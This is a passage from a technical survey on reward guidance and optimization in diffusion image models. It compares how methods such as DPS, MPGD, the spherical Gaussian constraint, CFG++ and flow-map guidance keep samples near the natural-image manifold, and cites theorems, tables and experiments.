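x′ = D(x + γ·J(x)·g(x))

at one fixed, low noise level, with step size γ. The Jacobian removes the normal part of the gradient, and the denoiser corrects the small departure that remains because a straight step leaves a curved surface. They also give a continuous version that lets the image stray from the manifold on the way and draws it back with a separate term, η·(D(x) − x).

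Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for three kinds of data:

- When the data are Gaussian on a flat subspace, the offset from the subspace shrinks by exactly the factor 1 − a at every step. If the reward has a single, well-curved peak, its value on the subspace approaches the maximum at a geometric rate, up to a term that shrinks with the noise.
- When the data fill a bounded convex region, the denoiser lies within a constant times σ of the exact projection. Rewards with a single peak again give geometric convergence. For other smooth rewards, at least one point on the path comes close to satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum.
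- On a curved manifold the denoiser's error is at most C·σ·|log σ|, a slightly better bound than the earlier one. The path must start near the manifold with small enough steps. It then stays near, and at some point on it the tangent component of the reward gradient is small. That point need not be the final output.

All three results concern optimization of the given reward on the manifold, so they address off-manifold drift and leave on-manifold exploitation alone.

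None of the experiments used images. In the most informative one, Zhang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on trajectories of a simulated unicycle, each a sequence of positions and the speed and steering commands that produced them. A trajectory lies on the manifold if carrying out its commands leads to its positions. They optimized the planned positions to follow a reference path, then ran the commands in the true simulator. Each number is an average over 100 trajectories, and lower is better.

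| Method | Circle: planned error | Circle: executed error | Circle: mismatch | Random path: planned error | Random path: executed error | Random path: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.38 | 1.49 | 0.22 | 6.54 | 6.36 | 0.21 |
| Gradient after denoising | 0.02 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 0.05 | 3.88 | 2.87 |
| Kharitenko and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 1.29 | 0.90 |
| Gradient before denoising | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

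When the gradient is added after denoising, the plans follow the reference path almost perfectly, but the vehicle executing them does not. This is off-manifold drift, and here it can be checked against a ground truth, which images lack. Applying the gradient before denoising removes most of the gap between plan and execution. On the circle, the Jacobian method gives a slightly lower executed error. The best guided plans still have more than twice the mismatch of unguided ones, so denoising reduced the drift without eliminating it.

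The advantage may also depend on the task. On three standard robot-control benchmarks, the new order raised scores only from 93.0 to 94.8, from 76.7 to 78.1, and from 44.47 to 44.53. Kharitenko and colleagues tested their method on a double pendulum and a unicycle, and it found trajectories that followed the reference much better than any in the training data. During the run, the iterates at times left the manifold, which put the measured objective far from its true value, but the method recovered in those tests.

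Both formulas are also difficult to use with image rewards because they evaluate the gradient at x itself. Early in sampling, x is mostly noise, but reward models are trained on clean images. Many guidance methods therefore evaluate the reward on the denoised estimate instead.

### Why the manifold is easier to learn than the density

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues assume an exact denoiser, though they note that a small, uniform error in a trained one simply adds to the error term. How small it has to be depends on what the developer wants from the model. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, expand the log-density of noisy images near the manifold:

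log p_σ(z) ≈ −dist(z)²/(2σ²) + log p(nearest point) + other terms.

Here dist(z) is the distance from z to the manifold, p is the density of the data along the manifold, and the other terms account for curvature and normalization. At σ = 0.01, the squared distance has a coefficient of 5,000, while log p has a coefficient of 1. Information about where the manifold lies is therefore far stronger than information about which images on it are common.

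Li and colleagues state this in terms of the error in the score. Samples concentrate on the manifold as σ goes to zero if the error grows more slowly than 1/σ². Recovering the right density along the manifold requires the error to go to zero. If it stays constant, the samples can follow any smooth distribution on the manifold. By Tweedie's formula, an error in the denoiser is σ² times the error in the score. So samples reach the manifold if the denoiser's error goes to zero at any rate, but they have the right density only if it goes to zero faster than σ².

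The same reasoning applies to rewards, because tilting the distribution by exp(r/β) adds ∇r/β to the score. For a fixed β and a reward with bounded slope, this term is bounded. In the limit of zero noise, it cannot move samples off the manifold, but it can move them along it with almost no resistance. This is a good reason to expect a diffusion prior to be better at keeping images on the manifold than at preventing reward exploitation.

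At any finite noise level, a strong enough reward still moves an image far from the manifold. In a normal direction, the pull toward the manifold at offset n is n/σ². A reward that rises by g points per unit of distance pushes the other way with strength g/β, so the two balance at n = σ²·g/β. With σ = 0.01 and g = 1, the offset is 0.01 at β = 0.01, equal to the noise level, but it reaches 1 at β = 0.0001.

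Experiments broadly support the claim that models learn geometry first. Li and colleagues trained a network on points from an ellipse in the plane and sampled at σ = 0.01. Even in this tiny problem, the samples were distributed around the ellipse substantially differently from the data. Their test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 measured only CLIP similarities, which are a weak measure of distance to a manifold. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) compares two kinds of blurring on MNIST digits. Blurring the density moves samples away from the manifold as fast as it moves them away from the training images. Blurring the score, which is closer to what an imperfect network does, sometimes brings samples nearer to handwritten fours that were not in the training set, so some of the error spreads along the manifold.

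Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, study how much data this takes. For a manifold of dimension k with m degrees of smoothness, the error in its estimated position falls roughly as N^(−m/k), where N is the number of training images. The error in estimating the full distribution, without assuming a smooth density, falls as N^(−1/k). With a billion images, k = 40 and m = 10, N^(−m/k) is about 0.006 and N^(−1/k) is about 0.6. These figures ignore constants, and nobody knows how smooth the manifold of images is. Their proof assumes accurate learning at moderate and high noise, and a restricted class of functions at low noise. In their training runs, the learned score aligned with the direction of projection early on, well before the model began to memorize its training images.

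### Where the correction weakens

All of this analysis treats the manifold as infinitely thin. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* notes that data lying merely near a manifold behave like data on it only when the noise is well above the data's thickness. The worked example makes the consequence easy to calculate. Suppose the points scatter vertically around the axis with a standard deviation of 0.05. An ideal denoiser now keeps a fraction 0.05²/(0.05² + σ²) of any vertical offset:

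| Noise level σ | Share of the offset that the denoiser keeps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 96% |

At σ = 0.01, a relaxed step with a = 0.1 removes only 0.4 percent of the offset, and denoising barely reduces even a push applied before it. The last steps correct little because the offset looks like ordinary variation in the data at that noise level, so changes the reward makes late in sampling are likely to remain.

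At high noise, an ideal denoiser returns a blurry average of the data, which generally lies off a curved manifold. Permenter and Yuan show that these early estimates still point in roughly the right direction, because the noisy image is so far from the data that any average of the data is a good target. The detailed correction has to come later, when the noise is low enough to avoid the blur but still larger than the thickness of the data around the manifold.

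Trained networks have their own problems at low noise. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, trained denoisers on 100,000 gray face photographs of 80 × 80 pixels, added noise to clean faces, and measured whether denoising brought them closer to the originals. It did when the noise was substantial, but the improvement was minimal at σ = 0.05, and at lower noise the output ended up further from the original than the noisy input. Some of that movement may be along the manifold, toward a slightly different but equally natural face, so the experiment does not directly measure drift off the manifold.

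They also compared two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces. The networks' denoising directions agreed closely at high noise, but at σ = 0.001 their cosine similarity was only 0.55. If their errors are unrelated, each error is about 0.9 times as long as the correction the two networks share. Errors of this size are too faint to see, but so are adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that alter a network's output. Pavlova and Wei point out that σ = 0.05 is already larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. The denoiser may therefore fail to remove an invisible pattern that raises the reward.

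The Jacobian is less reliable than the denoiser itself. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) treats the Jacobian of a trained network as approximately symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, as a covariance must be. Hen, Tirer and colleagues measured the Jacobian of an ImageNet denoiser at 256 × 256 pixels in *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) and found significant asymmetry and negative eigenvalues. A small change to the input along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue moves the output in the opposite direction.

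The ordinary training loss may not reveal such differences. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compared three ImageNet generators of different quality on the same noisy images. Denoising error did not distinguish the generators, but the better ones had larger leading Jacobian eigenvalues. Two networks can predict clean images about equally well and still respond differently to a small change in the input. This favors the update of Zhang and colleagues, which needs accurate denoiser outputs but not accurate derivatives.

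Finally, an optimizer can give the network inputs unlike its training inputs. Permenter and Yuan assume that the denoiser approximates projection only when the noise level matches the image's actual distance from the data. For an image with d pixel values, that distance is about σ·√d. For the 4,096-pixel pictures of the sculpted face, noise of σ = 0.01 puts an image about 0.64 from the manifold. If optimizing the reward moves the image to a distance of 3, it has far more corruption than σ indicates, and that corruption follows the reward gradient rather than a random Gaussian pattern. An ideal denoiser in the linear example would still remove it, but training doesn't require a real network to do so.

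The proofs assume that the denoiser is accurate everywhere near the manifold. Kharitenko and colleagues call their own version of this assumption rather strong, because training controls only the average error on randomly noised images. An optimizer that differentiates through the sampler can search for inputs on which the denoiser fails, and those inputs may contribute almost nothing to the average error.

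## Adding reward gradients during sampling

Guidance works with any differentiable reward and needs no retraining, but each correction gives the denoiser a noisy image that would rarely occur in training. The damage to the final image depends on how a method computes its corrections and when it stops making them.

### One guided step

Suppose the sampler has reached a noisy image z. A guided step has four parts:

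1. The denoiser predicts the clean image, x̂ = D(z).
2. The reward model scores the prediction.
3. Backpropagation, the usual way of differentiating a neural network, gives the gradient of that score.
4. The sampler takes its ordinary step toward x̂, adds a multiple of the gradient, and continues from the shifted image.

Early in sampling, x̂ is a blurry average of many possible images, and the reward model scores that average. Suppose half of those images show a black cat and half show a white cat. Each image would score 1, but their average, a gray blur, scores 0.2. The exact correction for the reward-tilted distribution is the gradient of log E[exp(r(x)/β) | z], where the expectation is over finished images x. Every finished image here scores the same, so the exact correction is zero. Guidance instead uses the gradient of the blur's score, so it still changes z.

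In *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) attribute artifacts to this substitution. They study the Jensen gap, which is the difference between the average loss of the possible images and the loss of their average. For a strongly convex loss and Gaussian uncertainty about the clean image, they prove that the gap is at least half the loss's curvature times the total variance, so it grows with the number of pixels. This does not quite establish that the substitution causes the artifacts, because the sampler uses only the gradient. With a squared-error loss and a variance that does not depend on z, the gap is the same for every z, so it does not change the gradient, however large it is.

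### Where the shifted image lands

A reward gradient can push an image outside the training data of the next denoising step with a change too small to see. A 256 × 256 color image has 196,608 values. At noise level σ = 0.1, the network trains on clean images plus random noise with a length of about 44.3 and a standard deviation in that length of only 0.07. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the gradient adds a push of length 5 at right angles to the noise, a typical pixel changes by about one and a half of 255 brightness levels. The noisy image then lies 44.6 from the clean one, four standard deviations further than the training average.

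The direction of the push is even more unusual than its length. Along any fixed pattern, random noise at this level has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a push of 5 along one pattern is fifty times the typical amount. The denoiser treats such a pattern as part of the picture and can remove it only if it has learned that natural images do not contain it. Whatever remains of the pattern is more prominent at the next step, because the sampler has reduced the ordinary noise.

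### Sending the gradient back through the denoiser

In 2022, Hyungjin Chung and coworkers introduced two early remedies, manifold-constrained gradients (MCG) and diffusion posterior sampling (DPS). Both address inverse problems, where the goal is to recover a picture from a damaged measurement y, such as a blurred photograph. The reward, −‖Ax − y‖², is highest when applying the known damage A to the restored image x reproduces y.

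Both methods differentiate the reward with respect to the noisy image z. By the chain rule, this multiplies the reward gradient g(x̂) by the transpose of the denoiser's Jacobian J. In the form that Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CFG++*, give for DPS, the sampler shifts the clean estimate and then mixes the predicted noise ε̂ back in. For a flow-matching model moving to time t′, the step is

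z′ = t′·(x̂ + γ·J(z)ᵀ·g(x̂)) + (1 − t′)·ε̂,

where γ sets the strength.

With an ideal denoiser, this removes the part of the gradient normal to the image manifold, as derived in the previous section. The theory behind MCG assumes that clean images fill a flat subspace, but Yang and colleagues object that the set of real images is curved.

Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, study the flat case, where images lie on a linear subspace, and prove that naive guidance can push samples off it. Naive guidance evaluates the reward gradient at the noisy image and adds it directly. If the gradient g is perpendicular to the subspace, all images on the subspace score equally, so good guidance should leave the samples unchanged. For the noise schedule they analyze, naive guidance instead shifts the average sample along g by more than 0.08 times the minimum guidance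 strength.

The alternative differentiates a look-ahead loss, (y − g·x̂)², with respect to z, where y is now a target value for the reward. The resulting gradient lies exactly in the subspace for every g and every data distribution on the subspace. This is because the ideal denoiser depends only on z's position along the subspace and always returns a point on it, so its Jacobian has no component normal to the subspace.

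They tested this with a trained network on data from a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space. The reward depended on a direction whose off-subspace part was nine times as long as its on-subspace part. Before guidance, the off-subspace part of a sample averaged 3.9 percent of the length of its on-subspace part. Look-ahead guidance largely preserved the subspace, while guidance without the Jacobian led to much larger errors. When the data filled a 64-dimensional ball, samples also strayed less with look-ahead guidance at equal reward.

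### How far guidance can raise the reward

Staying in the subspace does not mean reaching the best point there. Guo and colleagues study an algorithm that generates a batch, computes the reward gradient at the batch average, and uses it to guide the next batch. For concave rewards and a linear score network, the average converges to the point in the subspace that maximizes

r(x) − (λ/2)·‖x − μ‖²,

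where μ is the mean of the training data and distance counts for more in directions in which the data vary little. For Gaussian data, this is the peak of the reward-tilted distribution with β = λ.

The theorem requires λ to exceed the curvature L of the reward, so the pull toward the training data cannot become arbitrarily weak. For example, if the data have mean 0 and variance 1 and the reward is −(L/2)(x − 3)², which is highest at 3, the guided average converges to 3L/(L + λ). Because λ exceeds L, this is always below 1.5, less than halfway to the optimum. In the simulations, the reward under guidance also leveled off below its maximum, and reaching the maximum required updating the score network on the model's own outputs.

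This limit only partly protects images. Guo and colleagues also ran the algorithm on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a synthetic reward, made by replacing the last layer of an image classifier with random weights. The reward rose and then leveled off, reaching a higher value when guidance was stronger. Meanwhile, the pictures lost their detailed photographic backgrounds and became abstract and stylized. The random reward doesn't measure anything desirable, so the entire rise counts as reward hacking. Stable Diffusion also produces stylized pictures without guidance, so the images seem to have moved along the pretrained manifold more than off it, though the evidence is a small set of pictures.

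### Moving the clean estimate directly

Backpropagation through a large denoiser takes a lot of memory. Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD), which He, Murata and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids it by computing the reward gradient at the clean estimate and moving the estimate itself:

z′ = t′·(x̂ + c·g(x̂)) + (1 − t′)·ε̂.

This formula differs from the DPS step only in omitting the Jacobian, so it does not remove the normal component. A second version passes x̂ through an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and reconstruct an image, before taking the gradient. If the autoencoder can reproduce only natural images, this brings the estimate back to the manifold. The justification again assumes a flat manifold, as Yang and colleagues point out, and it requires a suitable autoencoder.

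Real autoencoders don't fit that role well. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder has 16,384 latent values. If the natural-image manifold has a few hundred or even a few thousand dimensions, the decoder can still produce changes in thousands of directions that lead off the manifold, and the projection doesn't remove them.

Leaving out the Jacobian does not seem to hurt on inverse problems. *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares DPS with FlowDPS and FlowChef, two methods for flow models that move the image as MPGD does but with different step weights. All three used a model distilled from FLUX.1-dev and were tested on super-resolution, motion deblurring and filling in a missing box, each on dog photographs and on faces. Both Jacobian-free methods had a better FID than DPS in all six tests. For super-resolution of dogs, FID was 59.99 for DPS, 43.29 for FlowChef and 34.58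 for FlowDPS. Differentiating a real denoiser's one-step estimate did not help in these tests, although an exact Jacobian might.

### Fixing the length of the push

When a sampler adds fresh noise of standard deviation σ_t around a mean μ, the result almost always lies near a sphere of radius σ_t·√d, where d is the number of values. The spherical Gaussian constraint of Yang and colleagues keeps the image on this sphere and moves it to the point that the reward gradient favors most:

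z′ = μ + √d·σ_t·g/‖g‖.

Here g is the gradient with respect to z, as in DPS. In practice, the method blends this direction with random noise and rescales the result to the same length. It does not assume a flat manifold, and it adds almost no computation.

The tests used 1,000 face photographs and measured FID (lower is better). The inpainting test hid about 92 percent of the pixels.

| Method | Inpainting | Super-resolution | Deblurring |
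|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | 39.19 | 144.5 | 95.04 |
| DPS | 21.19 | 39.35 | 44.05 |
| DPS with the spherical constraint | 15.77 | 30.30 | 28.22 |

Both MCG and DPS improved on three older methods on inpainting, where the older methods scored between 114 and 128. On super-resolution and deblurring, the best of the older methods beat MCG. Since MCG and DPS use the same gradient, the large difference between their results must come from other parts of their procedures.

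The constraint also allows much larger steps. In inpainting with only 20 denoising steps, DPS scored 12.08 decibels for similarity to the original photograph, while the constrained version scored 27.53 (higher means closer). However, the constrained version's outputs vary less, because the reward gradient replaces some or all of the random noise.

The sphere gives a guided step the length of typical random noise, but not a typical direction. Random noise has a component of about σ_t along any fixed pattern, while a fully guided step in a 196,608-value image has a component of 443·σ_t along the gradient, far larger than in any training example. The method may work because σ_t shrinks during sampling, so the largest guided steps come early, when many denoising steps remain to correct the errors they cause. The method also needs a sampler that adds noise, because in a plain flow sampler σ_t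 is zero and so is the sphere's radius.

### Guidance from the prompt

Most text-to-image systems use a push of this kind even without a reward. In classifier-free guidance, the denoiser predicts the clean image twice, once with the prompt (x̂_c) and once without it (x̂₀), and the sampler uses

x̂₀ + ω·(x̂_c − x̂₀).

With ω above 1, the result lies beyond both predictions. High values of ω improve the match to the prompt but oversaturate colors and distort structure.

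CFG++ keeps the weight between 0 and 1, so the estimate lies between the two predictions, and adds back the noise that the model predicts without the prompt. Chung and colleagues assume that the manifold consists of flat pieces, so a point between two others on the same piece stays on it, but a point beyond them may not. In *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026), CFG++ lowered FID from 22.13 to 20.50 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but raised it slightly on Stable Diffusion XL, from 22.29 to 22.80.

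Jia and colleagues propose a Riemannian method, which measures the cost of a step differently in different directions. If n is the unit vector along the model's score, their metric makes movement along n ten times as costly as movement at right angles to it. The cheapest way to follow the prompt is then to keep the rest of the push Δ and divide its component along n by ten:

Δ′ = Δ − 0.9·(n·Δ)·n.

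This brought FID down to 18.35 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 21.75 on Stable Diffusion XL, and an automatic rule for the strength of the push improved both a little further. Some of the benefit comes from avoiding excessive guidance. In a smaller test on Stable Diffusion XL, the full method lowered FID from 26.29 at a guidance scale of 15 to 25.10. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 reached 25.90, about a third of that improvement. Raising the ratio from ten to 50 made both FID and the match to the prompt worse than with no correction.

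The method assumes that the score is normal to the manifold, which is reasonable at low noise, but the score is only one normal direction. At a picture of the sculpted face, the manifold has 4,093 independent normal directions, and the metric treats the other 4,092 like tangent directions. Accounting for only one may be enough for classifier-free guidance, which pushes the sample along the difference between two of the diffusion model's own predictions. A reward model's gradient has no such connection to the prior, and Jia and colleagues did not test the method with one.

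### Why learned rewards are harder

Most of the evidence for manifold-constrained guidance comes from inverse problems, which are an unusually easy test. The reward is how well a sample matches a measurement, which is a degraded version of a real photograph. The original photograph therefore has nearly the highest possible reward, so following the gradient leads toward a natural image. A sample can score slightly higher than the original only by reproducing the noise in the measurement.

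An inverse-problem reward is also unaffected by most changes to the image. Fourfold super-resolution of a 256 × 256 image, for example, supplies 12,288 measured values for 196,608 unknown ones. The reward gradient is therefore zero in 15 of every 16 independent directions, and in those directions the prior alone determines the image.

A preference model has neither property. Its score responds to changes in almost any direction, and no real photograph determines where the score should stop rising. Huang and colleagues note that the images it scores highest may lie far from the manifold. This is consistent with the artifact tests by Hong and colleagues, in which several reward models barely distinguished clean images from broken ones.

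Using a neural network as the reward does not by itself make it hard to keep images natural. Yang and colleagues also guided a generator with a face-recognition network to make its outputs resemble a given person. Adding their constraint to an existing guidance method lowered FID from 39.61 to 34.29. But the target came from a real photograph, so a natural image could achieve the best score.

### Looking ahead to the finished image

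Huang and colleagues ran the most informative test with learned rewards. Their method, Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG), replaces the blurry denoised estimate with a finished image. It gets this image from a flow map, a network trained to jump along the sampler's path. Given a noisy image z at time t, the flow map X needs only one evaluation to return the clean image that the unguided flow would eventually reach.

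The method comes from a control problem. Let u be the push added to the flow at each moment. The aim is to minimize

∫‖u‖²/(2λ) dt − r(final image),

so that a larger λ makes pushing cheaper. The exact solution requires knowing where the guided path will end, which is what the sampler is trying to find out. For small λ, however, the best push is approximately

u = λ·∇X(z)ᵀ·g(X(z)),

with an error of order λ². The same formula gives the best push for any λ if the sampler may push only during the next instant, which is why Huang and colleagues call it greedy. DPS follows from the formula when a single straight step replaces the flow map, because such a step ends at the denoiser's average. Noise optimization corresponds to applying all the guidance at t = 0.

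The Jacobian ∇X has the same geometric effect as the denoiser's. Suppose the data lie on a smooth manifold and the flow takes every starting point to it. Then any small change to z moves the final image along the manifold, so multiplying the reward gradient by ∇Xᵀ removes its component normal to the manifold. Huang and colleagues prove this in their tangent-projection proposition, which, unlike the flat-subspace arguments, allows the manifold to curve.

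The paper compares the full method, FMRG-J, with FMRG-E, a version that takes less compute because it leaves out the Jacobian and uses u = λ·g(X(z)). Both guide FLUX.1-dev's flow map with a reward that is a weighted sum of HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP. The evaluation uses GenEval, a set of 553 prompts that specify objects, counts, colors and positions. An object detector that is not part of the reward checks the images.

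| Method | Network evaluations | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Flow map without a reward | 8 | 0.668 |
| Noise optimization (*ReNO*) | 58 | 0.716 |
| Best of 32 samples | 128 | 0.758 |
| FMRG-E | 100 | 0.766 |
| FMRG-J | 20 | 0.770 |
| FMRG-J | 100 | 0.800 |

Guidance clearly improved prompt following on a measure it did not optimize, so reward hacking does not explain all of the rise in reward. The version with the Jacobian had its largest leads over the version without it in assigning colors to the right objects (0.772 against 0.685) and in counting (0.884 against 0.828). Both scored about 0.29 on spatial positions.

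The difference of 0.034 between the versions can't be attributed to the projection alone, because they also differed in other ways. FMRG-J used one gradient step per interval and FMRG-E used three, the step sizes differed, and FMRG-J rescaled each gradient to match the speed of the flow. GenEval also measures what is in the picture, not whether it looks natural. The direct evidence about artifacts comes from the example images that Huang and colleagues show, in which FMRG-E reaches a higher reward but leaves artifacts, while FMRG-J preserves the picture better.

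The proposition does not fully explain those artifacts either. If the flow takes every starting point to the manifold, an image pushed with or without the Jacobian ends there, provided some of the flow remains after the push. The Jacobian guarantees that a small enough push never lowers the reward of the predicted image, while a push without it can. The artifacts must come from departures from this ideal case, such as the trained flow map's errors on unfamiliar inputs.

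On inverse problems, the two versions performed much more alike. FMRG-J agreed better with the original photographs in all six tests, by 0.10 to 0.82 decibels. FMRG-E had the better FID in five of the six, even though it used 100 network evaluations and FMRG-J used 400. This fits the explanation that projection matters more when the reward's optimum lies far from natural images, but a comparison of only two kinds of task, run with different settings, cannot confirm it.

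### Stopping the guidance early

All the FMRG GenEval results in the table come from runs that applied guidance only during the first quarter of the path, up to t = 0.25, and finished the image with the flow map alone. When Huang and colleagues guided FMRG-J to the end, the images showed artifacts of over-optimization. The images improved as guidance stopped earlier. At 100 evaluations, the GenEval score rose from 0.779 with guidance throughout to 0.787, 0.796 and 0.800 when guidance stopped at t = 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

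So tangent projection alone did not prevent artifacts. GenEval scores also barely reflected them, since FMRG-J with guidance to the end of sampling still scored higher than FMRG-E with guidance stopped a quarter of the way through.

The thickness of real data helps explain why late guidance does harm. If images scatter around the manifold with a standard deviation of 0.05 in a normal direction, as in the previous section, and the flow is exact, then the rest of the flow shrinks a normal push made at time t to 0.05/√((1 − t)² + (0.05·t)²) times its size. The Jacobian also scales the push itself by this same factor.

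| Time of the push | Share left in the final image, without the Jacobian | With the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 46% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% |

In either version, most of an early push's component in the normal direction disappears by the end of sampling, while most of a late push's remains. In the algorithm as Huang and colleagues write it, a run guided to the end makes its last push after the last flow step. The flow map there returns its input unchanged, so the Jacobian has no effect and the push adds the raw reward gradient directly to the finished image.

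Early stopping also preserves variety. Huang and colleagues solve a one-dimensional case exactly, with data that have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 and a reward of −(x − 1.5)². For λ = 0.75, which corresponds to β = 1.33, their formulas give these results:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reward-tilted distribution | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Exact solution of the control problem | 0.81 | 0.23 |
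| Greedy guidance to the end | 1.04 | 0.15 |
| Greedy guidance stopped at t = 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Greedy guidance moves the samples furthest toward the optimum and leaves them with less than a third of their original spread. It overshoots because each push is applied without accounting for later ones. Stopping guidance at 0.3 restores the spread of the tilted distribution, but the mean then moves only about half as far. Guidance therefore won't sample the tilted distribution at a chosen β unless the stopping time happens to compensate.

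Early stopping helped less on inverse problems. It improved results there when the budget was small and each push was large, but the benefit faded with more evaluations.

Work on classifier-free guidance supports weakening the reward gradient near the end of sampling. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (Esmati, Hyung et al., 2026) measured how strongly the guidance term squeezes neighboring images together or spreads them apart, and found that the effect was small for most of the path but rose sharply in the last steps. The paper proves that this effect grows without bound as sampling approaches the data, at a rate that depends on how the remaining uncertainty about the image differs with and without the prompt. Its method fades the guidance over time and weakens the guidance component along the score. On Stable Diffusion 3 at a guidance scale of 15, this lowered FID from 39.19 to 32.36.

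Adding fresh noise can also reduce artifacts that arise late in sampling. When Huang and colleagues used a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters as the reward, some images had minor artifacts. Mixing a little random noise into the image near the end of sampling reduced them, because the flow removed some of the artifacts along with the noise.

These repairs work on fine detail, but the sampler sets the overall composition early, while the guidance is still on. If a composition that leaves out part of the prompt has a higher reward, guidance can produce it in the first quarter of the path, and the unguided steps will then finish it as a clean, natural-looking picture.

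## Optimizing pixels, latents or the starting noise

Guidance corrects an image during sampling. A developer can instead treat the whole sampling process as a fixed function and use gradient ascent to search for the input that gives the highest reward. That input can be the starting noise, the latent code that goes into the decoder, or the text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. Without a generator, the developer can optimize the pixels directly. The same reward produces very different pictures depending on which of these the optimizer changes.

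One formula explains much of the difference. Write the image as x = G(u), where u is the variable that the developer optimizes, and let J be the Jacobian of G. If g is the reward's gradient with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives Jᵀg as its gradient with respect to u. A step of size η changes u by η·Jᵀg, so to first order it changes the image by

η·J·Jᵀ·g.

When pixels are optimized directly, J is the identity and the image moves along g. For any other variable u, JJᵀ stretches the gradient in directions where a small change in u changes the image a lot and shrinks it in the others. The choice of variable therefore acts as a kind of prior, even without a diffusion model.

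### Pixels

Gradient ascent on pixels usually ends in an adversarial pattern, which looks like static to a person but scores very highly. The score rises because many tiny changes add up. Suppose that moving any pixel value by one brightness level in the right direction raises the score by 0.00001. One such change would be unnoticeable, but making it in all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image raises the score by about 1.5.

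CLIP also leaves most of the image undetermined, because it compresses those 150,528 values into a 512-value embedding. For any image, at least 150,016 independent directions in pixel space leave the embedding unchanged to first order. An optimizer can therefore match a target embedding almost perfectly with an image that looks like noise.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognizable pictures out of CLIP without using a generator. They maximized the similarity between an image and a text prompt, but they wrote the image as a sum of pictures at many resolutions:

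x = ½ + ½·tanh(Σ resize(P_r)).

Here P_r is an r × r picture, with r ranging from 1 to 224, and "resize" scales each picture to full size. The tanh keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent changes all the components at once. At each of 100 steps, Fort and Whitaker averaged the gradient over 32 randomly shifted, noisy copies of the image and three versions of CLIP.

The factor JJᵀ shows why this favors coarse structure. Consider a simplified case without the tanh and with only two components, a full-size picture and a single value that brightens or darkens every pixel equally. A checkerboard of single pixels can grow only through the full-size picture. Overall brightness can also change through the single value, whose gradient is the sum of the gradients at all 50,176 pixel positions and whose change is added to every pixel. For the same size of gradient per pixel, brightness therefore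 changes 50,177 times as fast as the checkerboard. The intermediate resolutions give coarse shapes a similar but smaller advantage.

In an ablation, plain pixel ascent produced an adversarial pattern. Adding random shifts, noise and several CLIP models produced some structure but no coherent picture, while the full method produced a natural-looking image. The full method's images of an erupting volcano or of Cambridge on a winter night are recognizable and vary from run to run. Their power at spatial frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², as in photographs, but random cloud-like noise can have the same spectrum, so this is weak evidence of naturalness. The rest of the evidence is mostly example pictures. Fort and Whitaker report that quality varies between runs and prompts, and that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

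The method also had to suppress reward exploits that stay on the natural-image manifold. CLIP tends to score an image higher when the prompt is written in it, so Fort and Whitaker subtracted a multiple of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". Writing out the prompt is the same kind of shortcut as the written numbers that Black found in pictures of animals.

These results show that a change of variables and some random shifts can remove much of the static from an optimized image without any learned model of images. The absence of static is therefore weaker evidence that a diffusion prior was responsible.

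### Latent codes

When the optimizer changes the latent code, J is the decoder's Jacobian. Stable Diffusion's decoder turns 16,384 latent values into 786,432 pixel values, so to first order the image can move in at most 16,384 independent directions. If the reward gradient pointed in a random direction, about 1/48 of its squared length would lie in the space those directions span. The decoder therefore filters out most random pixel noise. But a reward gradient is not random, and the image changes the decoder can produce may still fool a network.

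*Latent Magic* (2023) crafts adversarial examples in the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder because that space is supposed to drop imperceptible detail and keep meaning. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimizes the same kind of latent code to make a classifier mislabel the decoded image. The decoder limits the form of the change but does not remove its adversarial effect. The attack also smooths the latent code periodically, so it does not rely on the decoder alone for structure.

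Small changes to a latent can also ruin the decoder's output. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) attacked several autoencoders by searching for such changes and found them vulnerable. A reward optimizer would cause this damage only if it raised the score, whereas the attacks were designed to cause it.

The denoiser seems more robust to adversarial changes than the encoder. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) tried to disrupt latent diffusion models so that they could not imitate an artist's pictures. Small changes to the pixels disrupted the encoding and made the decoded image messy. Changes made directly to the latent code, though allowed to be nearly ten times as large, left the denoiser's noise prediction reasonable. This suggests that latent codes near ordinary ones remain usable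 inputs for the diffusion model. The denoiser's robustness doesn't protect the reward model, which scores the decoded picture.

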